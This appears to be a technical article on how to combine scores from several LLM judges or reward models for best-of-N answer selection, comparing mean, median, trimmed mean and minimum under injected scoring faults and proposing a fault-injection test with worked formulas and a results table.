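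Without injected faults, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher. When the researchers replaced scores with the reference label plus unbiased normal noise, the average did slightly better, as theory predicts. All three rules improved as the researchers replaced more scores, which suggests the injected scores were more accurate than the judges' own.

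Acharya and colleagues also compared the panel of smaller judges, which has 38 billion parameters in total, with Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion. With random extremes at 30%, the single judge's error was 1.55. The panel did better even with a plain average, so about a quarter of its improvement came from using several judges, although the paper credits all of it to robust aggregation.

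### Why the Cauchy figures are hard to use

An error of 9.2 is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 4, since always answering 2 would give an error of at most 2. The geometric median of three judges tolerates one faulty judge. At a fault rate of 40%, two or more judges are faulty 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³). At a rate of 10%, this falls to 2.8%.

The figure of 4,951 is also unstable. With Cauchy errors, neither the average of three judges nor their geometric median has a finite expected squared error, so the measured value depends on the few largest draws. For 1,000 answers with five attributes, the average's error would typically be around 300, and would reach 4,951 in only a few percent of repeated runs. Acharya and colleagues quoted the largest gap among three benchmarks and five fault rates. The average does fail here, but a repeated run would probably not reproduce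 the ratio of 540 between the two rules' errors.

A range check would have prevented most of the damage. A Cauchy fault rarely leaves even one attribute between 0 and 4, so rejecting scores outside the scale would catch nearly every faulty set of five scores. The result for random extremes, where the robust rule reduced the error by 0.27 points, is more relevant to a system that already has this check.

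### Faults that coincide

The researchers injected faults into each judge independently, but their data suggest that real errors coincide. They recorded whether each judge's score for each answer was close to the reference label, and these outcomes had a correlation of about 0.5 between judges. If three judges each fail 10% of the time, and a common cause makes them succeed or fail together in half of all cases, at least two fail on 6.4% of answers, compared with 2.8% if all failures are independent.

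An injection test that gives every proxy the same failure rate can overstate how often two or more fail together, because in practice one weak judge may cause most failures. If three judges fail independently, one on 33% of answers and the other two on 1% each, at least two fail on 0.7% of answers. If all three failed at the same average rate, at least two would fail on 3.8%. The test should therefore use each proxy's own failure rate.

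The condition without injected faults also left out the judges' natural parsing failures, so the experiments do not show how the rules handle those failures at their natural rate. Acharya and colleagues consider a large test on natural failures the most important next step.

### Scoring accuracy and the quality of the winner

In these experiments, nobody selected an answer by its combined score. The root-mean-square error counts every answer equally, but best-of-N depends on the few answers with the highest combined scores.

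Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how different the two can be. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing that some prompts had better answers in general, which does not help to choose between them. Landesberg's measure of selection is

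recovery = (winner − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick),

where each term is an average true value. The judge's recovery was 21%. It chose the best of the four candidates 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Afrin and Shihab's small test on math problems gives a similar figure. Winners chosen by the mean of five judges were right 10% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random pick and 37% for the best candidate, so recovery was about a fifth. The best single judge clearly overrated its winners more than the panel mean did, but its winners were not clearly worse. A test that measured only overrating would have made the choice of rule look more important than it was.

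*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges also identified a verified answer less reliably among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. Some loss is unavoidable, because a judge that ranks the right answer above each of five alternatives 80% of the time, independently, ranks it above all five only 33% of the time. A developer therefore needs to test an aggregator with the number of candidates they plan to use.

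### An injection test for selection

Before paying for labels, a developer can count how often the rules choose different winners. If two rules agree on 97% of questions, switching between them cannot change the share of right answers by more than 3 percentage points. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, includes a similar check on 168,383 sets of three judges' scores. On two of the benchmark's dimensions, using the mean instead of the median would change more than half of the scores by over 0.05. The check has no true values to compare the scores with, so it cannot show which rule is better.

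If the rules disagree often enough to matter, the full test has six steps:

1. Collect several hundred questions with at least 20 candidates each, every proxy's score for each candidate, and trusted labels. Set half of the questions aside to confirm the final choice.
2. Apply each aggregator to the original scores, including natural failures, and record the true value of the winner for a growing number of candidates N.
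3. Raise individual proxies' scores at random by large amounts, and repeat step 2.
4. Do the same with large reductions instead.
5. Raise all the proxies' scores on the same randomly chosen candidates.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at several fault rates, including each proxy's measured rate and a few higher ones.

The test should inject faults before range checks and caps, so that it covers the whole pipeline. For reward models with an open-ended scale, the formula 10·u^(−1/α), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, gives power-law faults of at least 10 points. With α at 1.5, a u of 0.001 produces a fault of 1,000 points. For a judge with a fixed scale, the faulty score can be the top or bottom score. Every injection can use the same labels, because changing a score does not change the answer's true value.

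One labeled pool of K candidates gives the whole curve up to N = K without random draws. If r is a candidate's rank, with 1 for the highest score, it wins among N randomly chosen candidates with probability

C(K − r, N − 1) / C(K, N).

*RGDT-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions under written rules, uses this formula with 16 answers per prompt. Suppose four candidates, ordered from highest to lowest score, have true values of 3, 8, 7 and 6. With N = 2, the candidates win with probabilities 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, so the winner's expected value is 5.33. It is 6 for N = 1, 4.25 for N = 3 and 3 for N = 4. The expected value falls as N increases because the candidate with the highest score has the lowest true value.

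Ties need care because the median produces more of them than the mean. Scores of 7, 7 and 8 have the same median as scores of 7, 7 and 9, but a different mean. *RGDT-Bench* breaks ties by the original order of the answers, whereas Gui and colleagues average over tied candidates, which removes any advantage from being listed first. Ties can make selection much worse. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two candidates, asking the judge to compare them directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%.

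The number of questions limits how small a difference the test can detect. If two rules choose different winners on a share d of Q questions, the 95% margin for the difference in accuracy is at most about 2·√(d/Q). With 500 questions and disagreement on 10% of them, the margin is at most about 2.8 percentage points. Injecting more random faults into the same questions does not reduce this margin, because the sample of questions is still small.

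### Patterns to expect

The next table gives results for a case simple enough to calculate exactly. One candidate in ten is right, and all five proxies score right answers above wrong ones unless there is a fault. Every fault is large enough to override this difference, and fault sizes vary so widely that being right does not help one overrated candidate beat another. If a rule overrates a share a of candidates, the chance that the winner is right is

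(1 − a)^N · (1 − 0.9^N) + 0.1 · (1 − (1 − a)^N).

The first part covers pools with no overrated candidate, and the second covers pools where an overrated candidate wins. If the rule instead underrates a fraction a of candidates, the chance is about 1 − (0.9 + 0.1·a)^N. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores.

| Faults | N | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Second-lowest | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
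| None | 20 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1% of scores too high | 20 | 38% | 86% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1% of scores too high | 1,000 | 10% | 44% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of scores too high | 20 | 10% | 24% | 76% | 87% | 88% |
| 10% of scores too high | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 10% of scores too low | 20 | 70% | 85% | 88% | 85% | 70% |
| All scores too high on 0.1% of candidates | 20 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
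| All scores too high on 0.1% of candidates | 1,000 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

With 1,000 candidates, the median looks almost perfect at a fault rate of 1% but does no better than a random pick from the same pool at 10%. Testing at a single rate would miss how quickly the median can fail. The minimum handles overratings best, but with 20 candidates it loses 18 percentage points to underratings. That loss disappears with 1,000 candidates because so many right answers remain.

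The example omits ordinary scoring noise, and that noise favors the mean over the minimum. Real scores contain this noise, so the curves will already differ before any faults are injected. If the mean is best at that point and stays best at the measured fault rates, a more robust rule would only lose precision.

A labeled pool of 32 candidates cannot directly show how a rule behaves with 1,000. Raising the fault rate can partly make up for this, but each rule needs a different rate. The rate must be about 6% for the trimmed mean, 3% for the median and 2% for the minimum to produce as many overrated candidates among 32 as a 1% rate produces among 1,000. Using 6% for all three would make the median and the minimum look worse than they are. The mean cannot be tested this way because, at a 1% rate, it would overrate about 49 of the 1,000 candidates, more than the pool contains.

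### Results that should change the choice

When a single score is too high, the winner's true value may fall as the number of candidates (N) grows. If it does, the developer should cap the scores, select from fewer candidates or try a rule that tolerates more scores being too high at once, such as using the second-lowest score.

A large loss when scores are too low is evidence against using the mean or the minimum. In that case, the median is the safest of the five rules, and the second-lowest score is a compromise if overratings are also common. Before choosing a rule, the developer should rule out parsing failures recorded as low scores.

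If the loss appears only when all the proxies overrate the same candidate, the developer should add a different kind of checker and repeat the test. It is also worth injecting faults that make only three of the five proxies overrate a candidate, such as three reward models from one developer. These faults inflate the median but not the second-lowest score or the minimum, so a panel with several closely related proxies may need a more cautious rule than tests with independent faults suggest.

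An aggregation rule is a poor choice if it selects worse answers at realistic fault rates and better ones only at rates far above those measured. When a fault is too rare to appear in n labels, the developer can use about 3/n as an upper limit on its rate. If the choice of rule changes as the rate goes from zero to that limit, more labels would be worth collecting.
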